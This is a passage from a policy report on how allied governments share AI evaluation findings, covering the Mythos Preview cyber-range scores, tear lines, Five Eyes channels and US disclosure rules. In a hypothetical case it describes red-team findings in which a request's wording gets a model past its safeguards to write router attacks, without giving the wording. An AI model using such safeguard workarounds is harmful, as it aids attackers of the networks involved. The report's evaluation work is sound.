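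The two scores alone do not prove that the newer checkpoint is better. Wilson's method gives a range of about 31% to 83% for 6 of 10, which overlaps with the earlier range. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if both checkpoints were equally good. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found that the newer checkpoint was much stronger.

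The name "Mythos Preview" therefore doesn't identify which version UK AISI tested. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the stronger version to selected organisations on 7 April, while the weaker one was an early internal checkpoint. If this is right, an ally that relied on the first headline would have underestimated a model that some companies were already using.

### Should allies receive the test items?

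An ally that has the test items can check a result for itself. It might find a faulty question, or notice that a model got credit for a task it had not completed. It could also run more attempts. If a model succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts, the range for its true success rate would narrow to about 19% to 44%. Extra attempts would be particularly useful for cyber tests, because *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which openly offers its own set of simulated networks, found that results varied a great deal from run to run. It presented open tests as necessary for observing attack abilities under reproducible conditions.

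Test items should be kept secret for the same reason as DualChem's, which is that training a model on them spoils the test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments evaluating AI need their own tests for this reason. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, kept details of its methods confidential because it feared manipulation. Items can leak even when everyone acts in good faith. If an ally tests a model through a company's online service, the questions pass through the company's servers, and the company may keep them.

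New items can also be expensive to make. UK AISI had only two cyber ranges in May 2026, so a leaked solution to one would have spoiled half its collection.

NIST is trying a compromise in a programme launched in July 2026. Owners of test data submit it to NIST, which runs leading models on it and returns the scores. According to MeriTalk, developers can also submit models and learn how they performed, but may not train on the data. The programme starts with models that interpret images and text, using tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the American AI centre has also been working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

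Allied institutes could use a similar arrangement, in which one institute runs the test on a model that the other supplies. This would keep the questions secret, but the institute supplying the model would have to trust the other's scoring and could not check the questions for faults.

Alternatively, the ally could write new items to the same specification. A similar score on these would be better evidence of a real ability than a second run on the same questions. Writing new items would also reduce the risk of what Thurnherr called a research "monoculture", in which every institute depends on the same work and repeats its mistakes. But if the scores differed, the institutes might not know whether the difference came from the model, the items or the way they ran the test.

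On balance, institutes should keep their test items private while they still use them, and share the specification and software instead. UK AISI took a step in this direction in June 2026, when it announced that it was releasing parts of its evaluation software as open source. Two institutes could make an exception when they urgently need to resolve conflicting scores.

Secrecy also matters less as a test ages. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint has completed both of UK AISI's ranges, and the institute is building harder ones with active defenders. Once those are ready, it will have little reason to keep The Last Ones from its allies.

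### Sorting the Mythos Preview finding

UK AISI has acknowledged that it cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The table below shows which parts of this finding it could share. The institute has already published the score and the general method, and the other decisions are proposals.

| Part of the finding | Suggested decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score and average number of steps | Public release, with the exact checkpoint and the interval | Organisations need the warning, and it gives attackers little help |
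| General method, including the token budget and lack of defenders | Public release | Nobody can interpret the score without it |
| Techniques for getting the best performance from the model | Restricted exchange | Allies need them for comparable tests, but attackers could use them too |
| Files and solution for The Last Ones | No release while the test is in use, then restricted exchange | A leak would make later scores unreliable |
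| List of the stages each attempt reached | Restricted exchange | It shows where the model failed without giving the commands it used |
| Full transcripts | No release | They probably contain both attack steps and the solution |
| Any unrepaired weakness | Restricted exchange, starting with whoever can fix it | Allies may need to protect themselves, but wide circulation would help attackers |
| Access to Mythos Preview | No release by UK AISI | Only Anthropic can grant it |

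The list of stages would take little work to produce because the evaluators already group the 32 steps into nine milestones. An ally could use it to see whether the seven failures happened at the same point. If they did, one improvement to the model could raise its success rate sharply, and the ally would have good reason to test the next version soon.

The hardest decision is how much to share about a weakness that has not been fixed. UK AISI's report on the test describes no new way around Anthropic's safeguards. If the evaluators had found one, Anthropic would have needed the details at once to fix it. An ally whose agencies used the model might have needed a warning just as quickly, but the warning could have named the affected product and advised caution without explaining the attack.

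If UK AISI withholds the transcripts, an ally cannot confirm that the model completed the attack as the designers intended. UK AISI could let an allied evaluator read selected passages at its offices, so that it would not have to send the files abroad. The evaluator could choose an attempt and ask to see the passages around each milestone.

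## Choosing who receives a finding and through which channel

Once officials know which parts of a finding they can share, they must decide which allies should get them and how to send them. A government might trust Japan with a warning about a new model but have no agreed way to deliver it. Or it might have a secure link to an ally's intelligence agency, but the people who need the warning work at a civilian AI institute.

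### Five routes to an ally

Governments publish little about how quickly they pass AI findings to each other, so most of the speeds in this table are estimates.

| Route | Who receives the finding | How sensitive it can be | Likely speed | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI institutes | The partner institute | Restricted details, if the developer agrees; no published rules for classified material | Days | Every other ally |
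| Five Eyes intelligence or cyber agencies | Agencies in up to five countries | Highly classified | Hours or days, once an agency has the finding | The EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore; possibly the AI institutes' own staff |
| Defence science programme (TTCP) | Defence scientists in up to five countries | Normally up to SECRET | Months for planned work | The same six Network members, and civilian institutes unless a defence body involves them |
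| The Network | Institutes of ten members | Its published work is all public | Months for anything the members must agree on | New Zealand, Norway and other non-members |
| Open publication | Anyone, including attackers | Only details that are safe in anyone's hands | Days or weeks | Nobody |

An institute can probably explain a finding most easily by sending it directly to a partner institute, because both run similar tests and the recipient can ask about details. But this route depends on good relations between the two governments, which are not guaranteed even among close allies. In 2026, for example, the US government asked developers to hold models back from UK AISI.

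The Five Eyes cyber agencies are better placed to act on a finding about hacking, since they already help protect government networks and warn companies. They may be less able to judge whether the test behind the finding was sound. A finding about chemical weapons would probably have to go to different agencies.

TTCP has the clearest published rules on what a recipient may do with information, but it belongs to defence ministries. A civilian institute would need a defence body to take up its finding, and the defence scientists who received it abroad would need a reason to show it to their own civilian institute. AUKUS Pillar II has the same drawback and includes only three countries, despite calls to admit more.

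Officials can easily overlook open publication as a way to inform allies. It requires no agreement between governments and reaches every ally at once. If a result is harmless, publishing it also saves everyone from having to decide who may read it.

### What Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026

On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI safety first announced in May 2024. The renewal is the clearest public case so far of two governments choosing an allied channel for sensitive information about AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan to improve how they share information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They also plan regular exchanges on models' capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, as part of technical cooperation that mainly involves UK AISI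 and the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

This division lets evaluators discuss methods directly with the people who will use them, while sensitive reports go over systems that the two countries already trust. Neither government has to build a new secure network or negotiate new rules for classified material before sending a warning.

The Five Eyes route could be awkward for a civilian institute. Suppose UK AISI found that a model could break into a common type of office software. It might take the finding to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which could send it to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. That agency could warn Canadian companies straight away. But to find out whether the test was sound, it would have to ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose evaluators could help only if they were allowed to read the report. Neither government has described the path a report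 would take, so this is only a likely one. The governments could avoid the problem by giving a few evaluators at each institute the necessary security clearance.

The governments also did not define "sensitive reporting" in their announcement or state that it includes evaluation findings. An official could read the phrase as covering only intelligence about hostile states' use of AI. They did not say whether a report sent through a Five Eyes channel would go to Canada alone or to all five countries. They gave no timetable and did not promise either side access to a model. They said only that they would be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

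The rest of the partnership is less sensitive. Britain and Canada want to share lessons on making their societies more resilient and to develop compatible standards for AI security, so that more organisations recognise and adopt the same practices. According to the Cabinet Office, the renewal also builds on a joint warning the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued in June.

### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

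The heads of six cyber security agencies, two from the United States and one from each of the other Five Eyes countries, signed that warning on 22 June 2026. They told business leaders in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

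They recommended limiting unnecessary access to systems, installing security updates faster, dealing with unsupported software, tightening controls on who can log in, and rehearsing for incidents. They acknowledged that the advice was not new, but argued that AI had made it urgent by shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack.

The statement contains no evaluation results or model names. The agencies may have based it on findings they had shared privately, but readers cannot tell. It is therefore good evidence that the five countries can agree on a public message about AI, but weak evidence that they exchange test results.

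A joint message helps companies that work in several of the countries, because they get the same advice in each. It also lets each agency repeat the advice at home with the others' authority behind it, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) did two days later when it urged organisations across Canada to act. But an evaluator could not have learned from either text which model had prompted the warning or what that model could do.

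### What the Network's guidance covers

By contrast, the July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is detailed enough for an evaluator to follow, but it does not address urgent warnings. The Network wrote it mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers existing automated tests, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

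It advises evaluators to keep full logs and record the model's version, the company that served it, the settings, and whether safeguards were on or off. These records would make findings easier to share, because an ally that received a score would know what had been tested and how.

The Network also advises evaluators to divide their test questions into three separate sets. They use a handful, perhaps two to five, to see how the model behaves, and most of the rest, typically 70–80% of the total, to improve the prompts and settings. They keep the last 20–30% for the final score and do not look at those questions beforehand. If they calculated the final score on the same questions they used to adjust their prompts, it would be too high, and an ally that tried the test on new questions would probably get a lower one.

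The document does not cover the tests that tend to produce the most sensitive findings: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a human, and tests of what a model is inclined to do. It also excludes designing new tests and interpreting results. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network is a test of an agent, so the guidance would apply to it only in part. According to UK AISI, after meeting in Seoul in July, the members planned further guidance with particular attention to agents' abilities.

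The document also has no rules for passing findings between governments. The closest thing is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post that the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for a series by Network members. (ISED is the Canadian government department responsible for innovation and science.) The institute wrote that the public should get enough to understand a result, that trusted bodies such as governments can get more under suitable controls, and that developers may need everything, including the weaknesses.

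The institute named the Network's members as possible recipients of methods for breaking a model's safeguards, provided the sender transmits them securely. This would allow more sharing with the Network than Thurnherr's proposal, under which the British and American institutes would withhold clearly dangerous material from it. It also seems slightly at odds with Canada's arrangement with Britain a few months later, which mentions only Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The two are compatible if Canada uses "sensitive" differently in each. But the Network has published no secure system or common handling rules, so for now a Canadian official sending such a method would probably find the Five Eyes route easier.

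### The Paris plan for a public directory

Some governments and companies want to publish more evaluation results. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers at a meeting that ended with a declaration on AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report, gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a common public directory. They also agreed to build a common evaluation framework that draws on the Network's work, and to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents.

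A directory like this could be very useful to allies with small institutes. They now have to search for results across the websites of institutes and companies, which describe their tests in different ways. With a standard format, an evaluator in Nairobi could quickly see which version of a model another institute had tested and under what conditions.

Its value will depend on who contributes. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Of these, only France and Canada are members of the Network in their own right. Britain, Japan and the United States are not on the list, although Britain and Japan took part in the meeting and the US treasury secretary joined the discussion. The British and American institutes have tested many of the leading models before release, but the declaration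 does not commit either to submit anything.

Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, so the directory could still receive important results from developers, though Google and Meta did not sign. According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties. Neither news account explains who would decide whether a result is sensitive. If each contributor decides for itself, a developer could keep an embarrassing result out of the directory by calling it sensitive, and other governments would find it hard to object without seeing the result.

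Norway made a separate arrangement with Britain three days after signing in Paris. Norway does not belong to Five Eyes, TTCP or the Network, so Britain could not have sent it a finding through any of them. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the two countries will explore cooperation on civilian testing and defence through separate channels. UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The two national cyber security agencies would handle the parts that concern hacking. Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI would look for military AI systems to develop and test together.

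The statement creates no legal obligations and sets no rules for protecting what the two sides exchange. But a British official with something to tell Norway about a model would know from it which body to call, and could choose a different one if the matter was military.

### Should few allies know, or many?

The first reason to share a finding with few recipients is that each additional one raises the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the finding. The chance that at least one of n recipients leaks it is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 8% for the four other Five Eyes countries and about 17% for the nine other Network members. Real governments are not equally careful, and nobody knows the true figures.

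A small group can also act faster. Its members are more likely to have compatible secure systems, and fewer people have to agree before anyone can pass a finding on. Officials who have worked together for years also find it easier to trust each other because they know how their counterparts treat a confidential report. An institute that has never exchanged anything with a partner lacks that experience. Developers may also be more willing to approve sharing with one named ally than with nine.

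One reason to share findings more widely is that people use the models nearly everywhere. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories argued that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals can do so in Seoul as easily as in Ottawa, so a Five Eyes warning that never reached South Korea would protect only some of the people at risk.

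Governments outside Five Eyes also have something to offer in return. France, Singapore and the EU have contributed advice on evaluation to the Network's series. The Network has tested two open-weight models in ten languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*. Members translated 6,000 new prompts to find out whether a model's behaviour changes with the language. Five English-speaking allies would have found that much harder alone. The EU's AI Office also receives developers' risk policies under its code of practice, so it may have information about a company that a Five Eyes government would want.

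Advocates of wide sharing often add that excluding governments creates distrust. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of it in AI evaluation so far. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges between countries on assessing risks and pointed to the expertise of Japan's own institute, Libnanews reported. Her remarks suggest that Japan wants more exchange than it now gets, but she did not accuse anyone of excluding it.

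A more concrete danger is that an excluded institute might find the same flaw independently and publish the details before the developer has fixed it. The institutes that already knew about the flaw could prevent this with a short message saying that a fix is in progress.

On balance, it is better to share working attack methods with only a few governments, and warnings and test designs more widely. Officials can choose recipients separately for each part of a finding by asking which governments would make good use of it and whether that use is worth the extra risk of a leak.

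### Using a tear line

Intelligence agencies have long served both groups by writing a secret report and attaching a sanitised version that leaves out sources, methods and other details an enemy could use. The sanitised version is called a tear line because a line on the page once marked where the recipient could tear it off and pass it on. Many more people can read the tear line than the few who receive the full report.

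AI institutes could do the same with evaluation findings. Suppose an institute discovers before a model's release that one way of wording a request makes the model write working attacks on a popular brand of router. The wording succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts, so the plausible range for its success rate is about 22% to 50% by Wilson's method. The institute could share this finding in three versions.

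| Detail | Full report, for the developer and selected Five Eyes agencies | Tear line, for the Network | Public version, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact version | "A model due for release", or the name if the developer agrees | Name and exact version |
| What it can do | Attack a named brand of router | Attack common network equipment | Attack common network equipment |
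| Result | 14 of 40, with transcripts | 14 of 40, with the range and test conditions | 14 of 40, with the range and test conditions |
| How it got past the safeguards | Exact wording | Omitted | General description, if it is safe |
| Advice | Repair the safeguards, warn the manufacturer and watch for attacks | Check exposed equipment and test similar models | Install the latest updates |

The tear line has to contain enough for its readers to interpret the result. The Canadian institute's post provides a good minimum: the test's purpose, an outline of the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. In this example, the institute might have to describe the version without identifying an unreleased product. If the real test questions are too dangerous to share, ISED suggests describing how the evaluators made and checked them, perhaps with invented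 examples.

Removing the dangerous sentences may not be enough, because a skilled reader can sometimes work out what is missing. If the tear line mentioned that the attack involved the wording of a request, an attacker would know where to start looking. Someone who obtained both the Network version and the public version could also compare them. Before release, the authors should ask a colleague who has not seen the full report to try to reconstruct the attack from the planned versions.

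They should also write the tear line at the same time as the full report, so that the developer can approve all three versions together. If they wait until an ally asks, they may have to start a new review and ask the developer for permission again while the model gets closer to release.

Recipients of a tear line will know that other governments have seen more, and some may resent this. They also cannot check the result themselves. A named contact would help. An institute with a good reason to see the transcripts could ask for them, and the originator could decide on that request alone.

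The greater risk is that cautious officials remove so much that the tear line becomes useless. The sentence "advanced models may increase cyber risk" is safe to send to anyone, but it gives a Network member no reason to test a particular model or check particular equipment. Before sending a tear line, officials should be able to name at least one thing a recipient could do differently after reading it.

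## Getting a classified finding released to an ally

A tear line makes a finding easier to share, but sending it still requires permission. US officials have to make a foreign disclosure decision before any version containing classified American information goes abroad, even to Britain or Australia. The Pentagon's procedure is the easiest to study. Some of its rules apply only to military information, but an AI finding from a classified test would raise most of the same questions.

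### Who classifies a finding and chooses its marking

An official with "original classification authority" decides what information needs protection and sets its classification level according to how much its loss would damage national security. Hundreds of officials hold this authority, and they often set the level too high, according to a US Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

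Most people who write classified reports take the classification level from their sources or from an official guide rather than setting it themselves. If an evaluator designs a test around a SECRET intelligence report, the passages of the evaluation report that draw on it will normally be SECRET too.

The author also marks who may read the result. NOFORN bars all foreign readers, while "REL TO" permits release to the countries listed after it. A marking chosen in seconds can take weeks to change. An official who wants to send a NOFORN report to an ally has to persuade whoever produced it to change the marking or write a version without the restricted material.

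### What officials ask before release

The National Disclosure Policy sets the rules for releasing classified military information. The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992) puts that policy into practice. It contains five tests, and an official has to answer yes to all of them.

| Test, in plain words | What it could mean for an AI finding |
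|---|---|
| Does release fit US foreign policy towards this country? | A trade dispute could matter more than the skill of the country's AI institute |
| Would the risk to US forces be reasonable if the information leaked? | A score is easier to release than a working attack on a model the military uses |
| Will the recipient protect the information about as well as the United States does? | The institute needs cleared staff and secure storage |
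| Will the United States gain at least as much as it gives? | The ally could offer its own test results, or repair systems that US forces rely on |
| Does the release contain only what its purpose requires? | A warning needs the result and the affected product, not the transcripts |

The test of benefit is the hardest to apply consistently. The CIA's *Agency Participation in National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC)* (1975) reports that a 1970s survey of American intelligence releases found no objective way to measure "net advantage". Individual officers, often far below the level of policymakers, used their own judgement. The benefit of sharing an AI warning would be no easier to measure. But the directive accepts indirect benefits, such as a militarily stronger ally, which gives an official who wants to release a finding some room to justify it.

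An annex to the policy also sets the highest level of classified information that each country may receive in each of eight categories. An AI evaluation would probably count as applied research and development, and a report on foreign hackers as military intelligence, so an ally might be eligible for one at SECRET but not the other. The ally can't look up its own limits, because the annex is itself SECRET. The annex sets only the maximum and doesn't authorise any release, as DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a textbook for US officials, points out.

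### Who can approve it

The agency that produced the information decides first. Within the Pentagon, senior leaders delegate this power to foreign disclosure officers in lower commands. An officer can approve a release only if the information belongs to their own organisation, falls within the country's ceiling and passes the five tests.

A delegation of disclosure authority letter sets out what these officers can approve without going back to headquarters. It states the highest classification level, the permitted categories of information, who may release it and to whom. It also states what they can and cannot share, whether they can show it, describe it aloud or hand over a document, and whether they can delegate the authority. FAS's *Program Security Documents*, a chapter of a 1990s Pentagon handbook, recommends planning for foreign release at the start of a programme and timing each disclosure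 so that partners get information when they need it.

A letter like this could work well for a joint AI testing programme. It might let an officer give Australia and Britain scores, test conditions and lists of completed stages, classified up to SECRET, but require a separate decision for transcripts. Officers could then release routine results in a day or two. AcqNotes' *Delegation of Disclosure Authority Letter* states that the letter cannot be released to foreign nationals, so the partners would not see its terms.

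If a proposed release goes above a country's ceiling or fails one of the tests, the officer has to refuse it or seek an exception. The National Disclosure Policy Committee decides most requests for exceptions. The State Department, the Defense Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs vote on every request, and other agencies vote when a request concerns them. The secretary or deputy secretary of defence can also grant an exception alone.

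The request has to explain how the release would meet each test and what would happen after a leak. Pointing out that the country has received secrets before without losing them isn't enough. The committee should have ten full working days to consider a request, but preparing one can take longer. The Department of Defense noted that many cases run late because nobody has obtained the opinion of the US embassy or the regional commander.

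In war, a senior US commander can share information faster, disclosing material up to TOP SECRET to an ally fighting alongside American forces and reporting the disclosure afterwards. An urgent peacetime warning about an AI model would not qualify. Governments that expect to send such warnings could create a similar emergency power, with a named official who can release a short warning at once and answer for the decision later.

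American officials also have to avoid "false impressions", which means they can't suggest to an ally that classified information is coming before somebody has approved its release. This prevents embarrassing reversals, but it also makes it hard for an American evaluator to ask a foreign colleague whether a finding would be useful.

### Why membership and clearances are not enough

TTCP's memorandum and the AUKUS partnership give American officials a reason to share, but officials must still decide whether to disclose a finding. Under the directive, officials are to consider both the programme's goals and national security when they review requests made under a cooperative agreement.

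TTCP membership guarantees little, as Canada's recent experience shows. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth Imposed New Limits on US-Canada Defense Ties*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the US defence secretary issued a classified directive in November 2026 restricting military ties with Canada. The Pentagon said intelligence sharing would continue as before, but an official from a Five Eyes country said the United States had already been sharing less over the past year. The source was anonymous and the Post had not seen the directive, so the size of the change is uncertain.

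General security agreements are a separate requirement. The United States has them with about 72 countries. They cover how each side protects the other's secrets, what it does after a leak, and how its experts can inspect the other's security arrangements. An agreement helps a country pass the test on protection, but it doesn't entitle the country to any particular document.

The people who will read the information also need clearances, which their government confirms in writing. The Five Eyes countries accept each other's vetting standards, so an Australian evaluator shouldn't need a second background check by the Americans. But *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) reported that officials forward clearances by hand for each event, typically six weeks ahead, and that delays sometimes keep people out of the meeting. Sean Corbett, a retired British air vice-marshal, and James Danoy, a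 former US defence intelligence executive, proposed a shared database of cleared staff.

### When a third ally asks

Suppose Australia receives an American finding and Japan asks to see it. Under the standard American conditions, Australia can't pass it on, or even acknowledge having it, without written permission from the US agency that produced it. Japan would have to ask Washington, which would decide separately, based on the highest classification level it can share with Japan and how well Japan protects classified information.

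If Britain had contributed test questions to the same finding, the Americans would also need Britain's consent. The same principle applies between American agencies, each of which controls its own material.

Originator control can therefore be slow even when nobody objects. According to Corbett and Danoy, analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who wanted to discuss a CIA or NSA report with a Five Eyes partner had to ask the originating agency whether it had already shared the report. Confirmation often took weeks, even for reports that had been shared. The tracking number changed at each stage, which made it harder to find out who had received a report.

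Corbett and Danoy suggested removing originator control from most reports, or setting up a central office to clear them. For AI findings, removing originator control could lead both agencies and developers to withhold information. It would be safer for the originator to list the countries allowed to receive a finding when it first releases it. Each finding could also have a permanent reference number and a record of every recipient.

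### How the system fails in practice

The best-known failure is marking reports NOFORN by habit. Byman (2025), in an essay on US intelligence sharing, argued that the American system often defaults to NOFORN even when a report reveals no highly sensitive sources or methods. Corbett and Danoy found several reasons for this. The rules are scattered across many documents and partly contradict one another, so a busy analyst picks the safest option. Analysts risk punishment if they share too much and get little reward for sharing well. Disclosure work often falls to analysts with minimal training and other duties. Corbett and Danoy had also both seen colleagues re-mark releasable reports as NOFORN to make them look more credible.

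If an analyst considers a NOFORN source while writing a report, the whole report defaults to NOFORN, even if the analyst doesn't use the source. This habit is particularly bad for joint work, because a British officer working in an American agency could draft half of a report and then lose the right to read it when a colleague consults one NOFORN document.

Australia and Britain share a laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that updates the electronic warfare software on their F-35 fighters. An American squadron at the base does the same job for US aircraft. But regulations make it extremely difficult for the two sets of engineers to work together, according to the 2023 CSIS study *AUKUS Pillar Two*. The study linked this two-tier arrangement to the NOFORN marking on much US electronic warfare technology.

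Even after officials clear information for release, they may have no easy way to send it. The Five Eyes countries have a shared defence network, STONEGHOST, but Corbett and Danoy found that its national versions were not fully aligned. Partners had trouble looking up each other's addresses, chatting and sending email. Britain also deliberately keeps its defence intelligence systems separate from those of its intelligence agencies, so the problem is not only American.

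Most of this evidence comes from experienced insiders who want more sharing. Everyone Corbett and Danoy interviewed strongly favoured it; a security officer who had dealt with a leak might have given a different account. But other sources also point to over-marking. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that over-classification still hampers space cooperation with allies, according to Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies*. In October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that outdated procedures were causing incorrect classifications and making it harder for forces to work together. It is reasonably clear that over-marking is common, but not what share of reports it affects.

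### What Pillar II's information-sharing group was meant to change

The AUKUS partners added a working group on information sharing to Pillar II a few months after announcing the partnership. Its job was to expand and speed up the exchange of sensitive information so that the technology groups could do their work. CSIS called poor information sharing perhaps the main obstacle to AUKUS, and noted that Pillar II had no equivalent of the agreement that has let Britain and the United States share nuclear technology for decades.

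CSIS suggested a "Releasable to AUKUS" marking to replace NOFORN where officials apply NOFORN by default. American officials can already mark a finding "REL TO" Australia and Britain, so the new marking would not give them a new power. It would help only if it became the normal choice and officials had to justify using NOFORN.

A year later, Henneke and Stephens (2024), in *AUKUS Pillar 2 critical pathways*, drew on more than 170 organisations and found that most of the hard work remained. They thought poor risk management was arguably the biggest problem, because leaders announced a new vision while their staff still gained more from avoiding risk. They also wanted Australia to align its industrial security and data-sharing rules more closely with American ones. Two defence contractors, Raytheon Australia and Leidos, partly funded the study, and its evidence is mainly about companies. But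 its account of incentives closely matches what Corbett and Danoy found among intelligence analysts.

Little public evidence shows what the working group has changed. The partners have run joint AI trials, including one in May 2023 that used AI from all three countries to detect and track military targets. They must have shared some sensitive information. But a trial can go ahead with permissions granted for that project alone, so it doesn't show that ordinary releases have become easier.

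The rules seem to have changed little. A security checklist on STIG Viewer's *Foreign National (FN) Systems Access* (2025) still cites the 1992 directive, which refers to an intelligence post that the United States replaced in 2005. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to update the National Disclosure Policy and create a framework for revising its foreign disclosure policies to accommodate AI and other technologies, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025). The order came more than three years after the working group began, so Congress evidently didn't think the group had solved the problem, though it may have made useful progress in secret.

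### A finding that mixes company secrets with intelligence

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model in a classified setting, as its agreements with developers allow. An intelligence agency has intercepted a message suggesting that a hostile group wants to attack water-treatment plants, so the evaluators build a test around that scenario. The model completes most of the attack in the test, and the evaluators want to warn Australia.

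The first step is to establish which rules apply. The National Disclosure Policy covers information that the Defense Department produces or controls. CAISI is part of a civilian agency, so its own results might fall outside the policy unless a defence body had a large enough role in the test. The intercepted message falls under separate intelligence rules. For classified information in general, an executive order requires the originator's consent and equivalent protection abroad. Probably no single official could release the whole report.

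| Part of the finding | Who would have to agree | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| The score and a general description of the danger | CAISI, and the developer if its agreement requires this | Send first, as a warning |
| The unreleased model's name and details of its safeguards | The developer | Send the name if the developer agrees, and leave out the details |
| The intercepted message | The intelligence agency | Withhold it, or ask the agency for a tear line |
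| The test scenario | CAISI and the intelligence agency | Rewrite it so that it doesn't reveal what the message contained |
| Transcripts of the attack | CAISI, the developer and possibly the intelligence agency | Withhold them until Australia shows a specific need |

Under the Pentagon's directive, officials can't give a foreign government a private firm's proprietary information, classified or not, unless the owner consents or a law authorises it. A company in California could therefore stop an Australian with the highest clearance from reading a passage. The company's consent would not cover the intercepted message, so the evaluators need a separate permission for any passage that contains both proprietary and intercepted information.

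Splitting the report also saves time. Intelligence agencies should generally answer routine release requests within seven working days. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 80% chance of answering in that time. The chance that all three do so is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the warning needs approval only from CAISI and the developer, the chance rises to 64%.

### Should officials write for release from the start?

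Many of these delays happen because authors write a restricted report first and look for a shareable version later. Corbett and Danoy recommended making American intelligence releasable to the Five Eyes by default and requiring anyone who wants to mark a report NOFORN to justify it. Finished reports from Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation are already releasable to the Five Eyes unless a very senior official approves a stronger restriction.

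This goes further than a tear line because the main report itself is shareable, and the few details allies can't have go into an annex.

However, an author who knows that foreigners will read the main report may leave out the details that make it useful, and American readers may never open the annex. This risk is serious for AI findings because evaluators need the details of a weakness to check other models for it. Corbett and Danoy accepted a version of this objection for counterterrorism, where analysts often need to know more about a source to draw good conclusions.

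Supporters can answer that the present system produces thin reports too, because an ally often gets a late extract or nothing. The annex also keeps the full detail for those who can read it. To test whether the main text is still useful, the institutes could give an allied evaluator the shareable versions of ten old findings and ask what he or she would do after reading each one. An American colleague with the full reports could answer the same question. If their answers differed in most cases, the shareable versions would be leaving out too much.

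Another objection is that harmless reports can become dangerous in combination. In July 2026 the Pentagon moved 25 years of unclassified weapons test reports off its public website, arguing that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a picture of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). A long series of AI findings could reveal weaknesses in a similar way. But anyone could download the Pentagon's reports, whereas allied governments would have to protect shareable findings, so the objection is a better argument against publishing by default than against sharing by default.

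An instruction alone would probably not establish a new default. Since 2020 a Pentagon directive has instructed defence intelligence authors to write "with a presumption of release", but Corbett and Danoy still found the habit of using NOFORN two years later. Software that filled in the releasable marking automatically and prompted authors for a written reason whenever they chose NOFORN might work better. The Pentagon plans to have a limited AI-aided classification system running by about April 2027. It could help correct inflated classification levels, but ExecutiveGov's account of the plan does not mention decisions about foreign release.

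AI evaluators can avoid some of the problem by designing the test so that part of it can be released. In the water-treatment example, they could write half the tasks from public information and half from the intelligence. If the model did about equally well on both halves, they could send Australia the public half in full, including the questions. If it did much better or worse on the secret half, they would know the shareable result was misleading and could ask the intelligence agency for permission to say so.

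## Clearing export controls

A finding may need an export licence even after a foreign disclosure decision, because export controls also cover unclassified military know-how, such as drawings and test data. In practice, the burden falls mostly on companies, which build the leading AI models and some of the tests.

### Why a conversation can count as an export

ITAR, the American arms export rules, controls the items on the US Munitions List and the "technical data" about them, which is roughly the information someone needs to design, make, operate, test or repair them. The U.S. State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the rule that created the AUKUS exemption, confirms that technical data is legally a "defense article", just as a missile is. General science and information already in the public domain don't count as technical data.

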